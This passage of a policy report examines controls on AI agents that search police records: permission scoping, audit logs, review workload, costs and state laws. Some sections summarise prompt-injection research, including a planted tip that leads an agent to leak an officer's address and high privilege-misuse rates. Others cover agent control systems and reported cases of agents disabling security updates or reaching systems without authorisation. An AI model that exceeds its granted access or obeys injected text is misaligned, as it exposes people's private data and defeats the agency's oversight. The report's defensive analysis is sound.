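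Even the delegated entry doesn't show whether Ellis asked for Marsh by name or the agent found him in a report, so the agency still has to keep a record of her instruction. That record wouldn't settle who should be held responsible for the search.

The agent's name can also get lost on the way to the database. Suppose the detective's agent passes the address checks to a second agent. An actor claim can list earlier actors inside it, but the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking that chain (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*). McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds a similar gap between the different kinds of token. Both documents propose fixes but are still drafts. An agency that buys its systems from several suppliers should run a test search and see which names appear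 in the log.

### The overlap of three permissions

A delegated credential identifies the agent but does not decide what it may read. A sensible rule is to give it only what appears on three lists:

**Effective permission = what the user may see ∩ what the agency has approved for the agent ∩ what the case requires**

The symbol ∩ means the overlap. *Agent identity and permission management*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, requires part of this rule, that a person's own permissions limit what the agent does on requests she starts. That alone would stop the records clerk from using the agent's access to go beyond her own. The other two lists further limit what the agent can do.

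In this invented example, a detective wants to know who owns the car seen leaving a burglary and whether the owner appears in similar cases.

| Table | Detective may see | Agency has approved for the agent | Case requires | Agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle register | Every vehicle, all fields | Every vehicle; owner's name, birth date and address | Owner of one plate | Name, birth date and address for that plate |
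| Crime reports | All reports, 40 fields | Reports on adults, 12 fields | Burglaries in the past five years, 8 fields | Burglary reports on adults from those years, 7 fields |
| Plate sightings | Past year | Past 30 days | One plate on the night of the burglary | That plate on that night |
| Domestic violence reports | All | None | None | Nothing |
| Sealed juvenile files | None | All, for the youth unit | Any file on the owner | Nothing |

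All these permissions expire at six in the evening or when the detective closes the task, whichever comes first, even if nobody remembers to cancel them. By contrast, Robert Josett's login in Costa Mesa reportedly still worked six months after his department put him on leave.

If the crime table holds 400,000 reports and the detective can read 40 fields in each, the detective can read 16 million entries. The case requires eight fields from 6,000 burglary reports. Of those reports, 5,400 concern adults, and the agency has approved seven of the eight fields. The overlap therefore lets the agent reach 37,800 entries (5,400 × 7), about 0.24 per cent of what the detective can read.

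The software could narrow this again once the vehicle register returns the owner's name. If three reports named him and the software opened only those, the agent would see 21 entries. But it would miss a report that misspells his name, or one that describes his car without naming him. Language models are much better than older software at finding such reports. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent search all 5,400 reports but return only those it can connect to the owner or the car, with the passage that connects them.

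The database, or a program in front of it, has to enforce these limits. Telling the model to read only burglary reports is a much weaker control, because the model may misunderstand the instruction or other text it reads may override it. ASD's ACSC also warns against checking permissions only when the agent starts, since an attacker can exploit an old approval that is no longer justified. The database should check the token at every query.

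### Deciding what the case requires

An agency probably has a list of what each user may see, and it can write one for each agent. It is harder to specify what a case requires. The draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how to establish "least privilege", the minimum access a task needs, when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions.

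Researchers have built several systems to limit what an agent can do, and *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares some of them. In Progent, a language model writes the policy for a task, and any expansion of that policy needs approval. PAuth derives limits for each service from the user's plain-language request. Task Shield uses a language model to check whether each action contributes to the user's goals.

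All three base the policy on what the user asked for, which works poorly if the user is the one misusing the database. If a detective asks for her former husband's address, a policy derived from her request will allow it. An agency could instead write a template for each kind of case. The burglary template might allow access only to vehicle owners, nearby plate sightings and earlier burglary reports, whatever the detective types. She could still cite a false or borrowed case number to get the template, but she would get only the data it allows.

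Templates will sometimes be too narrow. If an old report names a co-defendant, the agent may need his file, and somebody has to decide whether it can have it. Asking the detective each time risks what NIST calls "consent fatigue", in which people who see too many requests click "allow" just to keep the work moving. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one remedy AI companies are developing. The detective could approve the planned searches once, at the start, and be asked again only if the agent needs to go beyond them.

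The overlap rule also treats each table separately. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether a user with access to the parts may also see the combined answer. The rule cannot resolve either question, so an agency would still need a separate control on dossiers.

### Why an agent might need less access than its user

An AI agent can open records that it should not, even though it has no personal motive to snoop. This is a reason to limit it to a small fraction of the 400,000 reports that the detective it works for can open.

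One reason to limit an agent's access more tightly than a person's is that people leave most of their access unused. A detective may be able to read every domestic violence report in the city but open only two a year because she has other work, so nobody notices that her access is too wide. If she tells an agent to find out everything about a man, it may open those reports on its first day. NIST expects over-broad permissions to become a bigger problem with agents, because agents work much faster than people and can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" towards a goal.

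Training can reduce this tendency. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small language model to complete tasks without using more authority than they needed. Their software compared each action with a list of permissions sufficient for the task. In a study of 400 tasks, the training cut excess use of authority by 6.99 percentage points without reducing the model's existing abilities. They concluded that such training is a useful addition to permission checks but cannot replace them.

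Agents can also mistake text in a record for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection when someone plants the text deliberately. Police files contain a lot of text from untrusted sources, such as anonymous tips, suspects' statements and messages from seized phones. If a tip ended with a request to add an officer's home address to the summary, a human reader would probably find it suspicious, but an agent might add the address.

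*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) measures how often malicious instructions lead agents to misuse their privileges. The researchers tested four language models, pairing each of 100 ordinary requests with five malicious instructions to make 500 attacks for every combination of model and agent design. Agents that chose each step as they went misused their privileges in 90.55 per cent of attacks on average, and agents that wrote a plan first did so in 79.05 per cent. The more capable models tended to be easier to mislead, apparently because they are better at following complex instructions, so buying a better model may not help.

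Those percentages come from carefully crafted attacks and are weak evidence of how often an ordinary tip would fool an agent. They are still a reason for an agency to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the agent can reach when they do.

An agent can misjudge a task even when no attacker is involved. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as long as possible, which disables security updates to avoid restarts. If a detective asks an agent for "everyone connected to the car", the agent might include the car's previous owner, the mechanic who serviced it and a neighbour who once complained about where it was parked. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents had reached real systems without authorisation that year.

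The case for narrower access is strongest for records that the agent seldom needs and that would cause serious harm if disclosed. It is weak for the vehicle register. If the detective looks up owners all day and the agent does the same for the same cases, letting it see fewer fields than she can would mostly create extra work.

### Security tests, and the tasks that still get done

A control that refused every request would stop every attack, so a useful test must also count the legitimate tasks an agent completes. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that sits between an agent and its tools and allows each action only if the agent holds a permission for it. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work, with 949 versions that contain an attack. They also used 1,054 attacks from another collection, InjecAgent. For each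 model, they measured how many ordinary tasks the agent finished, how many it finished while under attack, and how often it carried out the attacker's instruction. They ran each condition only once, so small differences between systems could be due to chance.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) takes a stricter approach by dividing the work among four components. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate approves or refuses it, an executor carries it out and an auditor records it. Each approval works once, and only for the exact action the gate approved. If the agent changes even one character of the action, it needs a new approval.

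On a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time when the agent acted directly and 7.7 per cent of the time under the full system. Jing then ran 66 of the attacks against the real implementation. The overall success rate was almost the same, at 7.6 per cent, but individual attacks often had different outcomes in the two tests. The system also refused 11.1 per cent of legitimate actions.

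Jing tested agents that run commands and change files, so these rates may not hold for database searches. If they did hold, about 27 of the 240 proper queries an agent ran on a burglary case would be refused. But tying approval to the exact action would suit the FBI's searches well, because it would reject a search term that an analyst mistyped after a lawyer approved the right one.

Another system, SEAgent, appears to interfere much less with an agent's work. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a form of mandatory access control, in which the organisation sets rules that users and agents cannot relax. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an agent with no protection, and in most settings it rarely blocked a proper action. An earlier system, IsolateGPT, completed up to 34 per cent fewer tasks and wrongly blocked up to 20 per cent of actions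 on tasks that needed several tools. However, those figures are IsolateGPT's worst results, and SEAgent's own designers ran the comparison. SEAgent's results also cannot be compared with those of Jing's system, because the tasks were different.

The results support scoping as a defence against outsiders who try to mislead an agent, but they are much weaker evidence for it as a defence against dishonest analysts. In AgentDojo and similar tests, the user's request is legitimate by definition, and the attack comes from text someone else wrote. If a police officer asked an agent for his former wife's address, such a test would count giving it to him as a completed task.

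An agency could easily adapt the method to its own work. It could write 100 ordinary requests based on old cases and 100 improper ones, such as a burglary detective asking about a colleague's divorce, and count how many of each the system allows.

### What NIST and allied governments recommend

In guidance published in May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity and limiting its access to the exact resources, operations and times it needs. Its credentials should expire when the job ends. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs, and people should decide in advance which actions need human approval.

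The guidance is stricter than most police forces would like. It advises organisations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Arrest histories and home addresses are sensitive on any ordinary reading, so a force that followed the guidance literally would not let an agent search them, however narrow its permissions. The guidance is not binding, and forces testing tools such as Flock's OS Investigate appear to have exceeded its limits already.

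It also tells organisations to prefer actions that they can reverse. That is sound advice for an agent that edits files, since someone can restore a backup. The advice helps less with searches, because once an analyst has read an address, the disclosure can't be reversed.

NIST has moved more slowly and has not told agencies to keep agents away from sensitive data. In its February 2026 concept paper, it mostly asked questions. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In September, NIST (2026) completed separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. Anyone who steals an agent's token may be able to search as that agent.

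*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), posted on 27 October, sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. One part of the system should set an agent's permissions while another chooses its actions, and the agent should be unable to change the log of what it did. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it plans to produce a practical guide with worked examples.

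None of this guidance was written for police searches of personal records. The three possible uses in NIST's concept paper are office work, computer security and software development. An agency can still use the principles, but it will have to decide for itself which fields a burglary case requires.

### When the user's own access is too wide

Limits on an agent do not stop its user from searching by hand. A detective who wants to find her former husband can still type his name into the ordinary search box and get his record with her login.

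Scoping removes the extra reach that the agent gives a misuser. In the earlier model of expected harm, an agent that refused everything outside the case would return the assisted misuser to the 30 people a day he could search for by hand. The harm cannot fall below that level, because the limit does not affect manual searches. It may stay slightly higher, since he can still use the agent on anyone a real case covers.

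To restrict access further, the agency has to narrow the detective's own access. It could hide domestic violence reports from burglary detectives unless a supervisor assigned them to such a case. Under the overlap rule, removing a table from her login also removes it from her agent, while she could still open the table herself if it were removed only from the agent.

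## What the controls cost legitimate work

Quotas, case justifications, approvals and scoping all burden honest analysts, who run most of the searches. The burden takes four forms:

- Time: analysts write reasons, and approvers and auditors read them.
- Delay: a search has to wait until somebody approves it.
- Lost searches: a rule blocks a useful search, or an analyst decides that it isn't worth the trouble.
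- Displacement: staff move the work to tools that their agency has not approved.

### Which costs anyone has measured

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of any of the four for AI-assisted analysts. Time should be the easiest to measure, because a search system could record how long each analyst spends on the reason box. British officials have already estimated how long other police paperwork takes. According to a Home Office case study, officers need nine hours on average to redact about an hour of video. Public Sector Executive, a trade magazine, cites a review estimating that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on case files and disclosure that led to no further action by prosecutors. Neither figure covers database searches, but an agency could count the hours its search rules take in the same way.

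Delay is harder to put a value on. The British office that approves requests for communications data set itself targets of up to four working days, but the targets do not show how long investigators waited or what they lost by waiting. A four-day wait may matter little in a fraud inquiry covering three years of payments but could be fatal in a search for a missing person.

Useful searches that analysts never run are the hardest loss to measure because they leave no record. When the FBI's searches for Americans fell, some FBI witnesses feared that analysts had stopped running useful ones, but nobody has worked out how many, if any, were lost.

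The evidence on whether strict controls push people towards unapproved tools consists of surveys. Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, reports that 27 per cent of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not approved, compared with 34 per cent of professionals in all industries. The figures come from Thomson Reuters, which sells software to governments and so gains when agencies buy approved tools. They show how many people use unapproved AI, but not whether strict controls drove them to it. Butler mostly blames slow procurement and heavy workloads. She also argues that outright bans lead people to hide their use, which is plausible, but she doesn't measure this.

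A control that pushes analysts onto outside tools can lose its benefits as well as further burden legitimate work. If a detective copies five search results into a chatbot on her own phone, her agency's audit log shows five entries but not the instruction she gave the chatbot or the dossier it wrote. An outside company also receives the data.

### A time budget for one day

In this invented example, a manual analyst runs 40 searches in an eight-hour day and spends three minutes writing a reason for each. An assisted analyst works on eight cases, and her agent runs 400 searches about 80 people for them. She spends three minutes writing a reason for each case.

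| Who writes the reasons, and for what | Reasons | Minutes a day | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual analyst, each search | 40 | 120 | 25% |
| Assisted analyst, each case | 8 | 24 | 5% |
| Assisted analyst, each person | 80 | 240 | 50% |
| Assisted analyst, each search | 400 | 1,200 | 250% |

The assisted analyst runs ten times as many searches as her colleague but spends a fifth as much time in total justifying them, or 3.6 seconds per search compared with his three minutes. He could reasonably ask to write one reason per case, as she does.

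Requiring a reason for each person is the better rule in principle, but at three minutes per reason it would take half the assisted analyst's day. If reviewers also spent a minute reading each reason, the agency would need one full-time reviewer for every six analysts. The rule is practical only if most reasons take far less than three minutes.

### The break-even condition

A control is worth having when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the value of the work it stops. Over a year, and counting the harm from displaced work against the control, the condition is:

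**e × H − U > T + D + L**

H is the expected harm from misuse without the control, and e is the share of that harm the control prevents. U is the extra harm from work that moves to unapproved tools. T, D and L are the values of the time, delay and lost searches.

| Term | What an agency can know |
|---|---|
| H, harm without the control | Unknown, because published cases don't give a rate of misuse |
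| e, share prevented | Mostly unknown, though replaying old logs gives an estimate for a quota |
| U, harm from unapproved tools | Unknown, because surveys count users and not harm |
| T, time | Easy to measure |
| D, delay | The wait is easy to measure, but its cost is not |
| L, lost searches | Unknown |

No agency can calculate whether a control is justified, because too many of the terms are unknown. It can, however, work out how harmful misuse would have to be for the control's benefits to outweigh the burden on legitimate work.

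Suppose 1,000 assisted analysts each spend 24 minutes a day on reasons, 220 days a year. That takes 88,000 hours, which cost $4.4 million at $50 an hour, the rate that Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent. Leave out delay, lost searches and displacement, and suppose the rule stops one misuser a year. The harm per person at which the rule breaks even depends on which misuser it stops:

| Misuser | People searched for | Break-even harm per person |
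|---|---|---|
| Has an agent search for 3,000 people a day for 30 days | 90,000 | $49 |
| Searches by hand for 30 people a day for 30 days | 900 | $4,900 |
| Looks up 13 people | 13 | $338,000 |

Many people would accept that a stranger searching through their police records does them $49 worth of harm. The last figure looks absurdly high for a glimpse of an address, but not if the address leads a violent man to the wife who left him. Putting a price on privacy is contentious, and an agency need not do it openly, but any agency that adopts or rejects the rule is making a judgement about how much privacy is worth.

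An agency could learn more about L by introducing the rule in a randomly chosen half of its teams, then comparing how many searches each half ran and how their cases turned out. A large agency would probably introduce the rule in stages anyway, so this trial need not cost much more.

### What AI saves analysts

Controls on AI use cannot reasonably take more time than the AI saves. The closest experiment to analysts' work comes from computer security. *Revealing the True Indicators* (2025) tested LANCE, a system that uses a language model to find signs of hacking, such as malicious web domains, in written reports. Analysts who saw its labels and explanations spent 43 per cent less time on each report, and the junior analysts also labelled more accurately. The analysts appear to have read different reports with and without LANCE, so easier reports or practice could explain part of the gain.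 The experiment also did not test searches of personal records.

Asylum work in Britain is closer in subject matter. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two small pilots from 2024. One tool summarised transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. Staff who had the summaries spent 23 minutes less per case reviewing transcripts than a comparison group, or 32 per cent less time. The second tool searched for official information about conditions in applicants' countries and saved 37 minutes per case. Samples of decisions showed no clear effect on quality in either pilot.

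Participants logged their own times, so the savings are less certain than they look. Specialists checked every summary before staff saw it and withdrew 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The 23 minutes does not appear to include the specialists' time. Some staff saved little because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The same omission would weaken a dossier, since neither the analyst nor an auditor could quickly check it.

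Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) surveyed 1,716 users of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, and 2,535 colleagues without it. After adjusting for differences in jobs and attitudes to AI, it estimated an average saving of 19 minutes a day, with 26 minutes saved on searching for information. Staff had volunteered or been nominated by their peers, and they reported their own savings. An earlier trial across 12 departments found a saving of 26 minutes a day but had no comparison group.

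Saving time does not always mean getting more work done. The Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to 1,000 staff and found that it saved most of them time, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). But some tasks took longer with it, and the evaluators found no evidence that productivity had improved.

The best-designed police trial found no meaningful saving in writing time. In *No man's hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 85 patrol officers to write reports with or without AI. Axon, which makes the tool, had been advertising one police department's testimonial that it cut writing time by 82 per cent, but Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that this figure came from officers' own estimates. The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026) cites two randomised studies that failed to confirm the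 savings, although officers believed the tool had saved them time. This mismatch is a reason to discount the self-reported figures from the British civil service. However, writing a report differs from searching and joining records, so the trial does not show that AI search tools save no time.

Police forces report much larger savings from tools that sift evidence. In 2024 Avon and Somerset Police tested Söze, which reviewed the material in 27 complex cases in 30 hours. The Independent's *AI could be used to solve Britain’s most notorious cold cases* says this would have taken a person an estimated 81 years. No force would have paid for 81 years of reading, so that estimate overstates the work saved. If Söze helped, it did so by finding evidence that detectives would otherwise have missed, which neither number measures. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*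 describes a kidnapping case in which 800 hours of footage were reviewed in three hours, which it says led to an early guilty plea.

Better evidence may come from pilots that the Home Office plans in up to ten forces during 2026–27. The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* says most forces' own measurements suggest higher productivity, but that more robust evaluation is needed before wider adoption. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* was due to finish in March 2026.

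A fast draft may also need a lot of checking. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI and public sources, finds that language models can produce a structured intelligence report but that few studies show one that has been verified. In one study it covers, no model wrote acceptable reports on complex questions about who was behind an attack.

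These results give a rough idea of how much time controls can take before they cancel out the time AI saves. Spending three minutes per case on a written reason would use about an eighth of the 23 minutes that the asylum summaries saved. But eight such reasons a day would take 24 minutes, which is more than the 19 minutes a day that DWP found Copilot saved office staff. If a tool saved analysts only that much, even the lightest rule in the time budget would take more time than the tool saved.

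### When requests outgrow reviewers

Faster analysts also create more work for their reviewers. The best figures come from software development, so they apply to analysts only by analogy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that set out to double its programmers' output with AI. The paper counts pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before adding them.

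Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

On these figures, people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many changes in total as before. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If an agency's approvers responded in the same way, the agency could report that they were handling more dossiers than ever, even though most of the extra ones were approved unread.

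The company's quality measures showed no sudden decline. For example, it did not have to undo a larger share of its changes. He and colleagues warn that such measures miss some defects, and wrongful dossiers are even harder to detect.

Suppose an agency's approvers can handle 36 dossier requests a day and receive 30. AI then triples the requests to 90, and the agency hires 50% more approvers, which raises their capacity to 54. The backlog grows by 36 requests a day. After five days, 180 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than three days if the approvers take them in order. The agency can hire more approvers, require approval for fewer dossiers, or let the approvers read less carefully, which is the easiest option because it needs no decision by anyone in charge.

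He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity along with output and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. An agency could do the same for dossiers before it buys the tool.

### "Need to know" and "need to share"

The argument against tight access controls is strongest where a missed search could lead to deaths. The 9/11 Commission called resistance to sharing information the biggest obstacle to analysis that draws on every source. In January 2000 the NSA held information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, a future hijacker, but it had not distributed the information, and nobody asked for it. In other cases, agencies sent information through restricted channels, or rules prevented them from sharing it when someone asked.

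The Commission blamed the principle of "need to know", under which officials must show that they need information before they receive it. It objected that this "assumes it is possible to know, in advance, who will need" the information. Staff could also face criminal, civil or internal penalties for sharing too much, but not for sharing too little. The Commission wanted a culture of "need to share" instead. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a 2004 law then ordered steps to make agencies share information about terrorism.

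A per-user template that limits an agent to the records a burglary case normally requires assumes that somebody can predict which records will matter. It might keep the agent from finding a connection that no detective thought to look for. Per-user controls also give analysts a reason to avoid searches they are unsure about, because an analyst can lose her access for an improper search but is unlikely to be disciplined for failing to make a useful one.

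However, the Commission was mainly concerned with barriers between agencies, and none of its examples involves an analyst who gave up because she had to type a reason. Its plan also kept some controls. Agencies would separate the content of a report from the details of how they had obtained it, so that more people could read the content. Anyone who needed more could search further, subject to the network's rules, and each query would leave an audit trail. The plan supports logs and restrictions on the most sensitive fields, but it counts against making analysts prove a need before they can see anything.

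Wider access also let one person take far more. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an American army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, including diplomatic cables that the State Department had made available on a military network. The department then cut that network off from its cable database. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 prompted the NSA to adopt a two-person rule.

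These leaks show that the Commission's "need to share" had a drawback, but they do not vindicate the old system. Manning and Snowden copied documents in bulk, whereas a single request might have brought out the information about al Hazmi. An agency can let analysts ask unexpected questions about one person while restricting mass searches and downloads. For AI agents, requiring review above a set volume may therefore harm intelligence work less than a narrow list of permitted records, provided the agent can still follow a lead outside the case once somebody approves it.

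### Cheaper ways to run the controls

An agency can keep its controls and still reduce the burden they place on legitimate work. Each of the main methods reduces a different part of that burden and creates its own opening for misuse.

| Method | What it mainly reduces | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved routine searches | Analysts' time and lost searches | Someone who needs only a routine record, such as an address |
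| Emergency use with later review | Delay | Someone who can make a private search look urgent |
| Sampling | Reviewers' time | Someone who makes a few improper searches among thousands |
| Automatic filling of case details | Analysts' time | Someone who cites a real case for an unrelated person |

Pre-approval works badly if it covers a whole type of record, because looking up a vehicle's owner is both the most routine search and the one a stalker wants. Pre-approval works better if the software first checks that the plate already appears in the case file. The detective could then immediately look up the car seen leaving the burglary, because its plate is in the witness statement, but she would still have to give a reason to look up her neighbour's car.

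Emergency use removes the wait but saves no work, because a reviewer still has to read the reason later. By then, a violent husband may have the address. The software could reduce that risk by messaging a duty supervisor when the search runs, so she can call the officer within minutes.

Sampling saves the most reviewing time but catches the least misuse. If analysts compile 600 dossiers a week and an auditor reads 60 at random, an analyst who compiles one wrongful dossier has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, and one who compiles five has about a 41 per cent chance. The auditor could catch more by reading every dossier about anyone who was not in the case file when the search began, and sampling only the rest.

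AI might also help reviewers check more reasons. British police have to write down their grounds for stopping and searching someone, and sergeants have to check them. Inspectors still found in 2021 that 14 per cent of 9,378 records lacked sufficient grounds and another 22 per cent had weak ones. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI enhanced supervision of stop and search* describes an AI agent that compares the written grounds with official guidance and drafts feedback for the sergeant to pass on. Six forces were due to pilot it between October 2025 and January 2026, with some areas going without it for comparison. The evaluators planned to measure the quality of the grounds and the time sergeants spend on supervision. But they planned to get those times by asking the sergeants, and police officers' estimates of time saved proved unreliable in the trials of AI report writing.

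Filling in part of each entry automatically could make it practical to require a reason for each person. The software can copy the case number and offence, and link to the record in which the agent found the name. It should leave the explanation to the analyst whenever the person is new to the case. Suppose that 50 of the 80 people in the time budget already appear in case files, and that the analyst takes five seconds to confirm each of them and 40 seconds to write a line about each of the other 30. The total is about 24 minutes, the same as writing a three-minute reason for each of the eight cases, and an auditor gets 80 entries to check instead of eight.

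## Whether controls should attach to the person, the tool or both

An agency can hold an analyst responsible for every search made under her name, build limits into the software, or do both. The evidence on this choice is mostly statutes, legal scholarship and one contract dispute. None of it measures how the choice affects misuse by AI-assisted analysts.

### Holding the person responsible

The main argument for attaching controls to the person is that only people can be disciplined or prosecuted. Zachary Klein went to prison for his Flock searches. An agency can switch off an AI agent, but an officer who used it to follow his former wife will still want to follow her when he has access to another product. Rules about people also don't need rewriting when the software changes. A duty to search only for work reasons applies whether an officer types in a number plate, runs a script or uses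 an AI agent.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, takes this approach. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. That includes people who employ AI agents to "unlawfully access data or information" that someone uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The order cites federal statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. It creates no new offence and gives agencies no instructions on supervising their own analysts.

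Prosecutors may struggle to use the computer fraud statute against a dishonest analyst. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant who had agreed to look up a number plate for money had not broken that statute, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. By the same reasoning, an officer whose login covers every plate in the state would not break it by having an AI agent look up his former wife's. Other laws may still apply. Robert Josett's guilty plea in California, for example, included unauthorised computer access.

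Under the *Van Buren* decision, liability depends on whether the information was in a part of the system that was off limits to the user. An agency that closes some records to an officer therefore makes it easier to prosecute him if he gets into them anyway.

### Building limits into the tool

Software can block a search before it does harm and apply the same limit to every user. Discipline works only if someone notices the misuse, and an analyst who thinks nobody reads the log has little reason to fear being disciplined. A software limit also means the agency doesn't have to guess which of its 1,000 analysts are dishonest.

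A limit on one tool doesn't restrict searches made with another, and whoever controls the settings can relax it. A refusal on its own also has no consequences for the person who asked. If the software rejects an officer's request for his former wife's address, he can reword it and try again.

### Combining the two

Under the combined position, a named person answers for each search and the agent has its own limits. Applying the earlier model of expected harm to invented figures shows what each part contributes. Suppose an agency has two misusers who each have an agent search for 3,000 people a day for 30 days, and two other misusers who each look up 13 people in total. Suppose the threat of punishment deters one misuser in each pair, and a software cap limits everyone to looking up 300 people a day.

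| Controls | People reached by the large-scale misusers | People reached by the small-scale misusers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 180,000 | 26 |
| Threat of punishment | 90,000 | 13 |
| Software cap | 18,000 | 26 |
| Both | 9,000 | 13 |

The cap limits mass searching far more than punishment does, but it doesn't affect small-scale misusers, who may include the most dangerous people in the agency.

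Combining the controls costs more and can blur responsibility. The detective may assume that any search the software allows is proper, while the staff who configured it assume that she will use her judgement. The agency should agree in writing beforehand who is responsible for what. The detective could answer for what she asks and how she uses the result, and the agency for the permissions it gave the agent. The contract could make the vendor responsible if the software fails to enforce those permissions.

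### California's and Utah's laws on police reports

Laws in California and Utah divide duties among several parties for police reports written with AI. Neither law regulates database searches, but both are useful models. California's bill became law in October 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 524* (2025). The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect in May 2025.

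| Who has the duty | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | Signs to verify that he or she reviewed the report and that its facts are true | Certifies that he or she read and reviewed the report for accuracy |
| Agency | Requires disclosure of AI use; keeps the first AI draft and an audit trail for as long as the report | Sets a policy on permitted tools and uses, with a warning that violations may lead to discipline |
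| Vendor | May not share, sell or otherwise use police data, with limited exceptions | None |

The California Penal Code's exceptions for vendors cover the agency's own purposes and court orders. Vendors may also access the data to fix faults, reduce bias and improve the system.

An earlier version of California's bill required the AI program itself to keep an audit trail, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Law enforcement agencies* (2025). The final law gives that duty to the agency, which is better because a program can write a log but can't be held accountable for losing it. The Assembly also narrowed the audit trail and added the restrictions on vendors, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *Law enforcement agencies* (2025).

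Agencies then have to turn these duties into instructions for staff. *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department manual, repeats the requirements on signatures, drafts and audit trails. Keeping the first draft would also be useful for dossiers, because an auditor could see what the agent wrote before the analyst edited it.

Utah's law may already cover some dossiers, because it applies to any "police report or other law enforcement record" that generative AI helped to create. But officers in both states vouch only for what the document contains, so an officer could truthfully certify an accurate dossier on his former wife.

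Utah legislators also considered regulating the software's settings. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required each agency's policy to name the settings that staff may not disable or bypass. Agencies would also have had to publish whether they used certain safeguards, such as a setting that inserts obvious errors into a draft to show whether officers read what they sign.

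The summary of a later substitute bill from the Utah Legislature no longer mentions settings. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 28–0 in February but did not pass the House.

### Whether a rule should name the technology

California's law also shows the risk of naming a technology. It defines AI only as software that drafts reports from vehicle or body camera recordings or reworks an officer's dictation. An agent that writes a report from database searches appears to fall outside this definition, though such an agent may reveal far more about a person.

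A tool-triggered rule applies only when someone uses a named kind of technology, while a technology-neutral rule applies to an act or its effect, whatever the technology. Supporters of neutral rules expect them to last longer. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, argues that American communications privacy law needs such rules. Cooper finds that 40 years of technological change have exposed gaps and inconsistencies in the law's main statute, enacted in 1986.

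The law professor Paul Ohm took the opposite side, arguing against technology-neutral surveillance laws in the Texas Law Review's 2010 symposium issue, *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology*. Neutral rules can let government power grow without a vote. A rule written when an officer could run 30 searches a day still applies when an agent runs 3,000, and no legislator has to decide whether the old safeguards are enough. A rule that names a tool becomes outdated when police adopt the next one, which may force the legislature to look at the subject again. That helps only if police must wait for a new rule before using the new tool. If they may use anything the law doesn't mention, the new tool falls outside the rule.

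Izant (2016) argues that Congress should specifically address the Stingray, a device that imitates a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and send an identifying number. Izant wanted Congress to standardise the procedures for using it instead of waiting for the Supreme Court to develop a rule. This approach suits a device with a distinctive function. AI is harder to regulate this way because an analyst can use the same language model to tidy a paragraph or to choose whom to search for.

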